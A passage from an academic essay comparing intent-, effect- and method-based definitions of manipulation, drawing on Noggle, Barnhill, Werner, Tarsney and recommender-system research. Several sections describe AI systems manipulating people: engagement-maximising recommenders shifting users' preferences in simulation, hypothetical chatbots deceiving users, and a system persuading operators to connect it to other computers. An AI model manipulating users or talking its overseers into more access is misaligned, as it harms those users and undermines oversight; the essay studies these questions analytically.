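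In another respect, Mills's definition is narrower than Noggle's because it leaves out influence that involves no reasons at all. Noggle retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was delivering his lecture from the hallway. The students offered him no reasons, good or bad. The philosopher Anne Barnhill makes the same objection in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, using the example of homeowners who bake cookies before an open house because the smell makes buyers more inclined to make an offer.

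The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed a stricter test of sincerity, which Noggle summarises. Persuaders pass if they offer only the reasons that convinced them, want to reach the truth or a genuine agreement, and arouse only emotions that they feel themselves on the same grounds. A politician fails if he fears immigration because immigrants may vote for the other party but gets voters to fear crime. Read strictly, the test is also failed by a vegetarian who gave up meat for the animals' sake and tells a friend about the health benefits, yet hardly anyone would call that manipulation if she believes what she says. Dowding sets out only sufficient conditions for not manipulating, not a definition, so someone can fail the test without being manipulative.

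### Hiding one's purpose

Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that manipulators can also use good reasons. Suppose a woman wants her colleague's job. She tells him about an excellent vacancy in another city and pretends to be thinking only of his career. Everything she says about the vacancy is true, and she believes he would do well to take it. If she is manipulating him, it must be because she hides her motive.

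Radim Belohrad (2019) considers hidden purposes essential to manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his claim that the manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". Gregory Whitfield (2020) says a manipulator must intentionally try to get people to want or do something other than what the manipulator thinks they want or intend. The manipulator must also use "methods that obscure and render deniable" the intentions behind the attempt.

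Whitfield's definition includes the colleague, whom Noggle's and Mills's leave out. It also seems to include a friend who lures someone to a surprise party with a made-up errand, so it suits people who think manipulation can be innocent. Whitfield extends it to tactics that change the situation more than anyone's mind, such as strategic voting and gerrymandering, the redrawing of electoral districts to favor a party.

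But a good deal of manipulation is open. Children who nag for ice cream and teenagers who press a friend to smoke don't hide what they want. Barnhill discusses a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow in which a wife tries to seduce her husband so that he will miss his weekly poker game. He accuses her of manipulating him, and she admits it at once. Whitfield sometimes retreats to the weaker claim that manipulators need only "plausible deniability". Noggle asks who must find the denial plausible, how plausible it has to be, and why it should matter. Politicians have good reason to conceal gerrymandering, but people have reason to conceal anything that others would object to, including car theft, so concealment doesn't explain what makes gerrymandering manipulative.

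Someone who defines manipulation by hidden intent could reply that nagging and peer pressure are some other kind of pressure. This is consistent, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

### Recklessness and unrecognised motives

Marcia Baron (2014) thinks a manipulator's state of mind need only be "a combination of intent and recklessness". In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the manipulator intends to get someone to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it. For example, a father who wants his adult child to visit may say whatever he expects to work, without considering whether the child deserves to feel guilty. He isn't trying to cause excessive guilt, and he may not believe he is giving a bad reason, but he disregards an obvious risk of doing both.

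Baron's formula can also include the nagging child and the teenagers, who conceal nothing. It excludes the woman who warns her neighbours about the water if she has reasonable grounds for her belief. If she had seen a test showing that the water was safe and ignored it, she would be reckless, and her sincerity wouldn't excuse her.

Baron adds that manipulators need not be aware of their intention, and Manne (2014) develops this idea with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks pay her too little attention. In Manne's telling, the presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne later suggests that people can even behave manipulatively "despite consciously intending not to".

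This is still a requirement of intent, though a weak one. In her workshop paper, Manne assumes that manipulative behaviour must be intentional, but denies that intentional behaviour must be entirely deliberate or transparent to the person. Joan therefore differs in her motive from a generous aunt whose presents happen to embarrass people. If Joan's presents became more lavish whenever her relatives neglected her, and stopped once they began to phone, the presents' effect on the relatives would explain her behaviour better than generosity does. Other people might well notice the pattern before Joan did.

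### What an intent requirement achieves

People constantly affect one another's feelings and choices by accident, and a definition that ignored intention might have to count all of this as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a man riding a crowded subway train to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but if he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door as it closes, he can't excuse himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable. Likewise, people always influence each other in non-rational ways, but that doesn't make it acceptable to do so on purpose.

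Intention also distinguishes cases that look alike outwardly. Barnhill imagines a father who spends a weekend telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to Brazil, when his real objection is the cost. She feels guilty and cancels the trip. In a second case, the daughter has embezzled money from her employer, and her father spends the weekend telling her it was wrong and she should return it. She feels guilty and returns the money. Barnhill considers only the first case manipulation, assuming that the father himself thinks the guilt he causes in it is excessive.

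An intent-based definition can also include failures, such as the father's unsuccessful attempt to make his child feel guilty. Noggle therefore starts from acting manipulatively, which is an attempt, rather than from the victim's condition. Barnhill objects that "manipulate" is a success term, so a person who was unaffected has not been manipulated. Manne's terminology accommodates both points, so the disagreement is mostly about words. She uses the verb only for successes and calls an attempt manipulative behaviour whether or not it works. If Othello had seen through Iago's plot, Iago would have behaved manipulatively without manipulating anyone.

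Defining manipulation by intent also fits with blaming people for it. Noggle's practical reason is that it makes little sense to forbid people to act manipulatively if they can't tell when they are doing it. If manipulation is an attempt to lead someone astray, the person making the attempt is in a position to know about it.

### Children, habits and the difficulty of proof

Children can seem manipulative before they are capable of complicated intentions about other people's beliefs and emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem about adults whose manipulation has become a habit or part of their personality, including some people with personality disorders. Youth or illness may reduce their blame, but it would be odd for a definition to imply that they cannot manipulate people.

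In 1996 Noggle accepted part of this consequence. Children who sulk to get attention often believe they are entitled to it, and in that case, he argued, they aren't acting manipulatively, though they may be selfish. But a defender of intent doesn't have to concede this. A small child who whines for ice cream has no theory of which emotions are appropriate, but certainly intends to get ice cream. Habit doesn't rule out intention either, since people who lock the door every night without thinking still do it on purpose. The objection therefore counts against the demanding definitions but not the lenient ones.

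Hidden motives pose a harder problem. Someone who insists on conscious intent can deny that Joan is manipulating her relatives, but then people who are good at deceiving themselves would escape the charge more easily than people who are honest with themselves. Accepting that Joan is a manipulator means giving up Noggle's assurance that people can always tell when they are manipulating someone. There would still be a point in forbidding what she does, because she could find out by listening to her relatives or thinking about when she gives presents, though she would have to do more than check her conscious intentions.

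Manipulation is hard to prove under any definition of this type. Noggle gives the example of Smith, who makes Jones very angry. To decide whether Smith acted manipulatively, an observer has to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Observers are most likely to know such things about their friends and family, with whom blame and punishment are often less appropriate than other kinds of moral persuasion. Noggle concludes that society should encourage people to feel guilty about their own manipulation instead of setting up a system to punish it. He suspects this is partly why the law prohibits fraud and perjury but few other kinds of manipulation.

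The difficulty is real, but Noggle may overstate it. Courts routinely infer intentions from circumstances, as the judges did in Pelley's case. Recklessness is often easier to prove than a plan to mislead, because evidence that someone ignored a warning may be enough. And if manipulation does depend on what people have in mind, the difficulty of finding that out may justify a legislator in regulating something else, but it isn't a reason to change the definition.

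### Sincere believers and the choice of standard

Noggle's definition implies that a racist who tries to spread racial fears he shares is not acting manipulatively, because he is moving his audience towards what he takes to be the proper attitude. Many readers have resisted this consequence. Gillian Brock raised with Noggle the similar case of an advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion but sincerely believes in the message. Noggle answered that such an advertiser is not a manipulator, just as an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not a liar. He stressed that sincere people can still do wrong, and that a sincere racist may be worse than one who is only pretending.

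This reply is coherent, but it makes the definition awkward for studying propaganda. A propagandist who believes a falsehood may frighten an audience as much as a cynic would. Political messages also tend to have many authors. Noggle pointed out in 2021 that dozens of people may work on a single campaign advertisement, and that some may think its argument is good while others know it is bad. Someone would have to decide whether to count the view of the majority, of whoever approved the advertisement, or of the person delivering the message.

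These problems arise because the definition relies on the influencer's own standard for reasons and emotions. Noggle considered two alternatives in 1996. One was an objective standard, but reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or just annoyance, and he doubted that an objective answer always exists. The other was the target's own standard, but influencers often don't know it, so they could manipulate people without being able to tell. Using the influencer's standard also keeps manipulation parallel to lying, since in Noggle's view people who say what they believe to be false are lying even if it turns out to be true.

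Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, gives another reason not to rely on the target's standard. Some people are irrationally submissive or guilt-ridden. If a woman already thinks she ought to feel guilty about everything, someone who exploits this isn't moving her away from her own ideal.

Jason Hanna (2015) prefers an objective standard. On his account, a manipulator intentionally uses non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse", and the manipulator's opinion doesn't determine what counts as worse. Hanna thus still requires intent, but applies that requirement to the means. Werner reports that Hanna also gives up the comparison with lying and the assumption that manipulators are always culpable.

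The two standards lead to different verdicts when the influencer is wrong. The woman who sincerely spreads the false alarm about the water may be manipulating her neighbours by an objective standard, if she relies more on their fear than on the evidence, but not by her own. If she instead thought the water was safe and invented the poisoning to frighten people, and the water happened to be poisoned, her neighbours' fear would be warranted. By an objective standard, she would have done nothing to make their emotions faulty. She would still seem to be a clear case of a manipulator, which supports Noggle's view, though the case of the racist politician who believes his own message supports Hanna's.

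Barnhill has suggested that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point, and examples in her workshop draft support this. Her verdict on the trip to Brazil depends on the father's own opinion that the guilt is excessive. But she explains arguments about whether a sad film is manipulative as disagreements over whether it makes viewers sadder than they ought to be. Those arguments don't depend on how much sadness the director thought appropriate. If usage is divided, it can't settle the dispute, and the choice has to depend on what the definition is for.

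### Werner's criticism of the influencer's standard

Werner tests the influencer's standard on people with bizarre or self-serving ideas about what is good for others. He imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group because he wants her to fear his own group and stop thinking clearly. The principal sincerely believes that a person like her should be fearful and submissive, so under Noggle's definition he isn't manipulating her. Werner's more extreme example is Egon, who believes that other people are in their ideal condition when they serve his interests. Egon lies, flatters and plays on emotions, but under this definition he never manipulates anyone while pursuing his own interests, because he isn't leading them astray by his own standard.

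Egon is an exaggerated case, but many people have a milder version of his bias. The more self-centred someone's idea of what is good for others, the less often Noggle's definition will count them as a manipulator. One would expect the reverse, since psychologists routinely describe narcissists as manipulative.

Werner also argues that the definition includes people it should exclude. Suppose the principal still thinks it would be better for the student to remain uneducated, but professional habit leads him to treat her with respect and teach her something useful. He would then count as a manipulator, even though he is behaving well, because he is influencing her away from what he considers ideal. This objection depends on treating awareness as intention. The principal may know that he is moving the student away from his ideal for her, but he isn't trying to. Noggle's original wording requires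 an attempt, so it excludes him.

Werner also objects that Noggle's definition gives too little guidance to people who want to avoid manipulating others. Noggle hoped that they would examine their own intentions. His definition requires them to respect what they themselves think is ideal for the other person, but it doesn't specify how far to put themselves in that person's place. If they only ask what they would want in the same position, they may ignore the other person's needs and values. If they imagine having all of the other person's values, they are no longer applying their own standard. Werner thinks nobody can resolve this without taking a view about what is actually good for the other person, which Noggle wanted to avoid.

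Noggle modified his position in 2018, before Werner wrote. He proposed using the influencer's standard to decide whether an individual was guilty of acting manipulatively, and suggested that objective criteria might be better for public policy questions, such as whether doctors should use nudges. Werner replies that this leaves two concepts with no systematic connection, and that judgements about individuals would still depend on beliefs that other people can't check. In 2025 Noggle published a theory that defines manipulation by the mistakes it induces and gives more weight to how the influence works.

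Werner doesn't think a purely objective standard would solve the problem, because it would imply that one person can manipulate another by encouraging an attitude that both, after careful reflection, sincerely consider right. He finds mixed definitions more promising, although more complicated. Barnhill offers one in her draft, which keeps the manipulator's own ideals as the standard but adds that the target must fall short of them in ways that are typically against the target's interests, or likely to be so in the circumstances. She adds this condition because of a fictional adviser who tells President Bush that invading Iraq will help to get him re-elected. The adviser encourages selfishness that he himself considers excessive, but Barnhill sees this as advice, not manipulation.

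### The version that survives best

Baron's combination of an aim and recklessness fits these cases best of the five mental states, provided the aim doesn't have to be conscious. It includes failed attempts and open nagging, and it excludes accidents because the manipulator must be trying to get something from the other person. It also fits with blame, since people can reasonably blame someone who ignores a known risk of misleading or wearing down another person.

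Baron's version also handles sincerity better than Noggle's and Mills's definitions. A propagandist who believes a rumour and repeats it despite clear warnings that it may be false is reckless, but one who has checked carefully and is still wrong is not. Egon has almost certainly noticed that other people object to serving him, so he would count as reckless despite his sincerity. Joan remains a borderline case. She is reckless only if she has some inkling that her presents make her relatives uncomfortable, though Manne would probably count her as manipulative even if she had none.

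Nearly all persuasion, including the most honest, involves an intention to get someone to do something, so under the weaker requirement it is mostly recklessness that has to distinguish manipulation from other persuasion. Recklessness is always about some particular risk. A father who presses his child to visit without regard for whether the child can afford the flight is reckless, but that alone doesn't make him manipulative. He has to be reckless about the risk that his influence will work in the wrong way, for example by misleading the child or, as in Michael Klenk's account of manipulation as carelessness, by failing to reveal any reasons to visit. Someone who adopts Baron's version therefore still has to say which ways of influencing people are the wrong ones, and the influencer's state of mind can't settle that.

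## Definitions by effect

Effect-based definitions can count a notification that makes people anxious as manipulation even if no one meant it to have that effect. They differ over which effect matters: a change in behaviour, a change in beliefs or preferences, an impaired decision, or harm.

### Four kinds of effect

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues use "manipulation" to mean more or less the same as influencing other people's behaviour. That suits research on how organisms affect one another, but as a general definition it implies that a sign manipulates people when it makes them walk round a wet floor. It also excludes cases in which someone acquires a false belief but doesn't act on it. By this definition, nobody would have manipulated the widow in *Amélie* if she had gone on living as before.

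A definition by change of belief or preference would include the widow. Some research on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see, equates manipulation with any significant change in preference. As *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out, people also change without being manipulated, and many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps its users informed. The definition also leaves out people who give in without changing their minds. A parent who buys ice cream for a nagging child may still think it a bad idea.

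The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". If this describes a result, it excludes the wet floor sign and informative news, because neither distorts how anyone decides. But some manipulation leaves the target's judgement intact. In an example from Rudinow, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to hospital and asks the psychiatrist to admit him. She sees through the act, but has to admit him under her hospital's rules. She believes nothing false and makes the only decision open to her, yet he seems to have manipulated her.

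Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, considers a definition by harm, under which speech is manipulative when it leads people to act against their own interests or the moral good. He rejects it because an AI system could exaggerate the short-term health benefits of exercise without counting as manipulative, so long as its listeners would be better off exercising. Under the same definition, Tonya's friend would not be manipulating her, no matter how he played on her feelings, if she was better off without her abusive partner.

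Someone who wants to keep harm in the definition can say that damage to a person's autonomy or deliberation is itself a harm. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* mentions this reply in connection with organ donation. Far more people register as donors when donation is the default, because changing a default takes effort. One could argue that the default harms them by superseding their deliberation, even if the result is good. But then "harm" means an impaired decision, and the definition no longer depends on whether the target ends up worse off.

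### The case for looking at effects

Tarsney's main practical argument for an effect-based definition is that it doesn't require anyone to know what an AI system intends. Philosophers disagree about whether present systems have beliefs and intentions, and even if they agreed, it would be hard to find out what a particular system intends. Sometimes there is no human intention to use instead. A language model may invent a slander about a real person without anyone wanting it to. A political campaign may use a model to write individual messages to voters, some of which may be misleading without the staff knowing. Tarsney also argues that a system that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

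*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) suggests that unintended manipulation may be a much greater threat than people deliberately using generative AI to manipulate others. Whether or not this is true, anyone who wants to protect the targets has reason to care about both threats.

An effect-based definition also doesn't exempt sincere people. Egon can still count as a manipulator even if he appeals to his own peculiar idea of what is good for other people, and so can a propagandist who believes the rumours he spreads.

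But the definition still depends on a hidden fact. In Noggle's example of Smith and Jones, an observer who cares only about effects can ignore Smith's opinions about anger, but has to know how angry Jones would have been if Smith had said nothing.

### What people would endorse with full information

Tarsney's own definition depends on both a statement's effect and the target's judgement. An AI system's statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where they have all the relevant information and enough time to think. It is deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under the same conditions.

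Tarsney asks what choices people would endorse for themselves as they actually are, which may differ from what they would do if fully informed. For example, a person might have an excellent reason to look for more information before acting, even though they would have no reason to do so if they knew everything relevant. Tarsney calls the conditions under which people make this judgement only semi-ideal because researchers should be able to create them, or something close to them, and observe what people then think. This approach is meant to avoid controversial judgements about what is rational or good, although somebody still has to decide which information is relevant.

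The definition correctly excludes accurate news reports and good mathematics lessons, because both move people towards beliefs they would endorse with full information. It counts the algorithm that sends anxious notifications as manipulative if its users would prefer to spend less time online once they knew how it affects them and had time to reflect.

The definition has odder results for the false alarm about the water. If a chatbot had given the warning, the warning would have been deceptive and manipulative, however good the chatbot's evidence was, because neighbours who had seen accurate test results would have gone on drinking. Tarsney could accept this, since he wants stricter standards for AI than for people, partly because AI can produce personalised messages on an enormous scale. But applied to human beings, the definition would count people as manipulators even when they had taken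 every reasonable care.

The definition also excludes some beneficial manipulation. Tonya would presumably endorse staying away from her abusive partner. If a chatbot used false stories to frighten her into staying away, its statements would count as deceptive but not manipulative, because she would endorse the choice. If it used her fear to persuade her without giving her any false beliefs, its statements would count as neither deceptive nor manipulative.

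### Failed attempts and likely effects

If a definition requires an actual effect, a father who tries and fails to make his child feel guilty has not manipulated anyone. Barnhill would accept this, since she regards "manipulate" as a success term. But this requirement makes the definition a poor guide to conduct. If two fathers use the same words and only one child sees through them, only the other child's father is a manipulator. A company that sent a misleading message to a million people could point to everyone who ignored it, and its record would look better as people got better at resisting.

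The obvious reply is that a likely effect is enough, as it is under some laws. Barnhill's definition, in the published version that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, requires that the target actually fall short of an ideal, but the damage to her interests need only be typical or likely. In its later wording, Tarsney's definition of deception depends on how a statement tends to affect people's beliefs.

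This reply lets a definition by effect cover most failed attempts, since a guilt trip that would work on many adult children counts as manipulative even if it doesn't move this child. The definition still excludes hopeless attempts. A man who tries to hypnotise a stranger with a pocket watch is unlikely to have any effect, though he is trying as hard as any manipulator.

A likely-effect definition also raises the question of whose response counts. Suppose a message affects one adult in a thousand. It is unlikely to affect an average reader, but very likely to affect that one adult if an algorithm has picked her out. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* reports a similar argument by Willis that tests based on how a reasonable person would respond are of little use when a seller can aim an advertisement at a particular individual at a particular time of day. The definition should therefore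 consider the people the message was likely to reach, including what made them targets.

An effect is the difference between what happens and what would have happened otherwise. Anyone who measures it must therefore choose among several possible baselines.

### Harm compared with what?

Philosophers have worked on the same problem in defining harm. On the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. They compare how well off the person is, U(actual), with how well off the person would have been if the agent had taken some default action, U(default):

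Harm = the expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

The expectation is over what might have happened under the default action, given what did happen. Because of the "max", only cases in which the person would have done better under the default add to the harm. The benefit has the same formula with the two terms reversed, so it counts only cases in which the person would have done worse under the default. The expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the difference in expected welfare between the action and the default.

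Richens and colleagues illustrate why it helps to separate the two with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Out of 100 patients, the first treatment cures 60 and has no effect on the other 40, of whom 20 die. The second cures 80 and kills 20. Under either treatment 80 patients survive, 30 more than with no treatment. But the first treatment harms nobody, because everyone who dies would have died anyway. The second kills 10 patients who would have recovered without treatment, so its expected harm is 0.1 deaths per patient, which can't be seen from the survival rate alone.

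A chatbot might correct some people's mistaken beliefs about a medicine and mislead an equal number of others. Its average effect on accuracy would be zero, even though it had misled many people who would otherwise have been right.

The formula requires a default action but doesn't specify one. Richens and colleagues discuss Alice, who doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs that would have made him happy. If the default is that she gives him the clubs, she has harmed him, which seems absurd. If the default is that she keeps them, she has merely failed to benefit him. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the natural default is that she hands them over, so she harms him by keeping them. Bob ends up without clubs in both versions, but the default changes because Alice owes him the clubs in the second. Richens and colleagues conclude that no single default suits every situation,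 and they regard the freedom to choose one as an advantage of their definition. A medical researcher has a similar choice between comparing a drug with a placebo and comparing it with the standard treatment.

Harm is also difficult to measure by effect when someone else would have done the same damage. If Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, Bob is no worse off than he would have been without Alice. Richens and colleagues explain why Alice still harmed him by calculating the direct harm of her theft, holding fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing. The same problem arises for manipulation, since a platform that spreads a false rumour could argue that its users would have seen the rumour on a rival platform. Whether that excuses the platform depends on whether the question is about its direct effect or its overall effect, and the formula can calculate either.

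*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a rival formal definition that assigns values to outcomes and includes a "default utility", so someone has to decide how well off people should be by default. This sort of choice is easy in some settings. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with systems that help human experts make predictions, which can naturally be compared with the expert deciding alone. Such a system can do harm only in cases that the expert would have got right unaided. There is no equally obvious comparison for a social media platform.

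### How preferences would have changed anyway

Comparing a platform's users with what they were like when they joined is the simplest way to measure its effect, but it is inadequate because their preferences would have changed in the meantime anyway. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, therefore tried to estimate "natural preference shifts", the changes users would undergo without the recommender's interference. Ideally, they wrote, these would be the changes in people who had access to all content and were able to process it. Since no such people exist, they substituted users who receive random recommendations.

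Their method starts by training a model on records of what users saw and chose, to learn how preferences develop. They then use the model to predict how the same users' preferences would develop under a new recommender and under random recommendations. Finally, they estimate how much users would have valued the items they choose under the new recommender if their preferences had developed naturally. If they would have valued the items much less, that is a warning that the recommender may be changing people to suit its content.

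Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose preferences they could observe directly. They trained one recommender by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to maximise long-term engagement. Its recommendations scored 7.49 for engagement when judged by the preferences users ended up with, but −1.09 when judged by their natural preferences. When the researchers also rewarded the recommender for content that suited users' initial and natural preferences, engagement fell to 5.28 and the score by natural preferences rose to 4.57. These results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold. The researchers had designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would increase engagement, and they acknowledged that real people are more complicated.

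In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove a recommender's incentive to change what they call a "delicate state". A state is delicate if it is hard to say what it ought to be and easy to damage on purpose, and a person's political beliefs may be an example. Farquhar and colleagues train the system on the rewards it would have received if the delicate state had developed in some "natural" way, so the system gains nothing by changing it. A designer can specify the natural development by simulating a trusted default policy, writing a rule for how the state usually changes, or freezing the state as it is.

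All three versions reduced the drift in simulated users' preferences without noticeably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. Some drift remained because the simulation assumed that users become more interested in whatever they see, so even completely random recommendations changed their preferences. A system with no incentive to alter people can therefore still alter them, which matters if manipulation is defined by its effects. The result also casts doubt on using random recommendations to represent no influence.

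Later work has made the comparison more general without finding a baseline that always gives good results. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) say that a system influences someone if that person's preferences would have developed differently had the system done nothing. They don't claim that all such influence is bad, since it may be the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. If designers forbid any change to how preferences would have developed without the system, its best option in most of the paper's examples is to do nothing. If designers let the system act but judge the results by the preferences people would have had without it, the system gives up the chance to help people develop better ones and can still influence them in undesirable ways.

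### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 20% of a group of users hold a certain belief when they join a platform, and 32% do after six months with its recommender. The figure would have been 28% with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, and 18% if they had never used the platform. A regulator has decided to investigate any platform that raises the share by more than 10 points.

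| Baseline | Share holding the belief | Effect | More than 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same users at the start | 20% | 12 points | Yes |
| A chronological feed | 28% | 4 points | No |
| No platform | 18% | 14 points | Yes |

All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The 14-point difference is the effect of the whole platform. Using the platform even with a chronological feed accounts for 10 of those points, and the recommender's ranking of posts accounts for the other 4. The 12-point difference combines the platform's effect with the effect of everything else that happened in those six months, which alone would have made the belief slightly less common.

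The 4 points are also a net figure. The recommender might have led 4% of users to the belief and nobody away from it, or led 9% to it and 5% away. As with the two medical treatments, the totals don't show which happened.

A good experiment could estimate any of these differences, but it couldn't show which one the regulator should use. The company would probably prefer the chronological feed, arguing that users chose to join and that it is responsible only for how it ranks other people's posts. A critic could reply that the company designed the whole platform, and that a chronological feed isn't neutral either because it favours whoever posts most often. They disagree about what a platform owes its users, much as the verdict on Alice depended on whether Bob had paid for the golf clubs.

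Other baselines also involve judgements of this kind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* mentions comparing a company's recommender with a competitor's. By that standard, if every company's recommender became equally manipulative, none would count as manipulative. Using people's initial beliefs as the baseline treats those beliefs as the ones to preserve. Another baseline is how users' views would have changed without the recommender. If users would have become more left-wing, more right-wing or more polarised, using this baseline means accepting that change as harmless.

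The choice of baseline is only partly a value judgement, because some baselines are wrong for a given question. Someone deciding whether to replace a recommender with a chronological feed should compare those two. Even with the right baseline, a measured change in belief isn't necessarily harmful. If the belief in the example were a true one, such as that a certain medicine has a dangerous side effect, a 14-point rise might be a public service.

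### Asking users what influence they want

Another way to separate welcome from unwelcome influence is to ask the people concerned. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender consider their answers. Platforms could also ask users afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Someone who asks a recommender to help her learn more mathematics would have no complaint when it changes her interests accordingly.

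The answers may depend on when the platform asks. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but will become a conspiracy theorist and want to see them constantly if an AI system shows them to him. A system that maximises the sum of his approval at each moment will show them, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his initial displeasure. L. A. Paul and Sunstein have proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off after it, which would allow the system to change Bob in this way. Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated people into approving of it, and he requires that they judge it beneficial both before and after.

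Asking only beforehand isn't enough either. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. If his AI assistant goes by his original wishes, it will encourage him to become a poet and keep him unhappy.

Carroll and colleagues extend Pettigrew's idea to every set of preferences a person could come to have. A system's behaviour is "unambiguously desirable" if, according to all of those preferences, it is at least as good as the system doing nothing. This would protect Bob, but in his case doing nothing is the only option that passes. The test can therefore prevent a lot of useful influence. It also requires a baseline again, because designers must define what doing nothing means.

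Many platforms profit when people stay longer than they meant to, which gives them a reason not to ask users what they want, or to ignore the answer. Some wishes also deserve no help, such as a wish to hate a neighbour more. People can also agree to a result without agreeing to every way of bringing it about. A woman who asks an app to get her running may want the change beforehand and be glad of it afterwards, but still object when she learns that the app made up the encouraging messages from her friends.

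## Definitions by method, and the view that no definition is possible

The woman who wanted to take up running got the result she asked for but still objected to how the app produced it. Means-based definitions start from complaints like hers, although most also include a condition about the influencer's intentions.

### Hidden influence

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence. In the passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, an influence is hidden if the target isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The definition fits framing well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than that 10% die. A surgeon who picks the first wording to get a patient's consent relies on the patient not noticing its effect. The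 definition also fits gaslighting, and it helps explain why people worry about platforms that quietly adjust what each user sees.

Open nagging and peer pressure are as much of a problem for this definition as for definitions by hidden purpose. Klenk (2021) collects further cases in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless*. In one, from Gorin, a recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for a promotion. The colleague openly wants her to relapse, and drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk. Klenk's own example is Zaire, an expert in online advertising. She knows exactly why she sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches, but they still make her doubt her plan not to have children.

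Klenk also objects that Susser and his co-authors make manipulation depend on success. They say that, strictly speaking, manipulators succeed only if the target is unaware of "their machinations". On this view, if a car buyer realises that the salesman is appealing to his pride, the salesman hasn't manipulated him. Klenk thinks that this makes manipulation depend on the victim's alertness or luck, that it suggests victims may be at fault for not noticing, and that it encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

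This objection is weaker than the open cases. Iago wouldn't have deceived Othello if Othello had seen through him, but nobody concludes that being deceived is the victim's fault. A supporter of the definition could also use Manne's terms and say that the salesman behaved manipulatively without manipulating anyone. Or they could define manipulation as attempted hidden influence, but that definition would depend partly on intent, because nobody tries to hide something without a purpose. The word "machinations" already suggests a schemer. Without a schemer, hidden influence can be innocent, as when a nurse assists at an operation and the patient never notices her.

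### Bypassing reason

Cohen thinks the most popular account of manipulation is that it bypasses or subverts reason, a formula he traces to Lawrence Stern in 1974. The clearest case would be subliminal advertising, if it worked as people commonly imagine. A message urging viewers to drink Coke would flash too briefly for them to notice, and they would buy Coke without having thought about it. But if "bypass" means leaving out deliberation entirely, the definition is too narrow. It excludes all ten tactics Irving might try on Tonya, since she deliberates whichever one he uses.

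If "bypass" means any influence that doesn't work through reasons, the definition is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would include dressing up for an interview, graphic warnings about smoking, and asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do. Cohen adds that "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a taunt, depending on the speaker's tone. Tone isn't an argument, so almost all speech would be manipulative under this definition.

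One could reply that some emotions, such as fear of a real danger, are part of reasoning well, so the warnings about smoking would not count as manipulation. But then somebody has to decide which emotional appeals are reasonable, which is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

Manipulators also don't have to subvert anyone's reasoning. Cohen discusses another of Gorin's examples, in which Jacques believes in God and is convinced he would have no reason to live without God. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him, hoping Jacques will kill himself. Jacques reflects for a while and then kills himself. His ability to reason worked throughout, so if James manipulated him, the fault must lie in why James offered the arguments.

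### Trickery and pressure

Noggle's 1996 definition and Mills's both treat manipulation as a kind of trickery. This fits Iago's manipulation of Othello and gaslighting, but nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail needn't involve any trick.

Cohen argues that manipulation and deception can each occur without the other. He cites research showing that people who ask to go ahead of someone at a photocopier succeed more often if they give a reason, and that "because I have to make some copies" works just as well as saying they are in a rush. The sentence is true, but using it as a substitute for a real reason is manipulative. A grumpy man who knows the way to the market but tells a passer-by that he doesn't has lied without manipulating him, because he wants only to be left alone.

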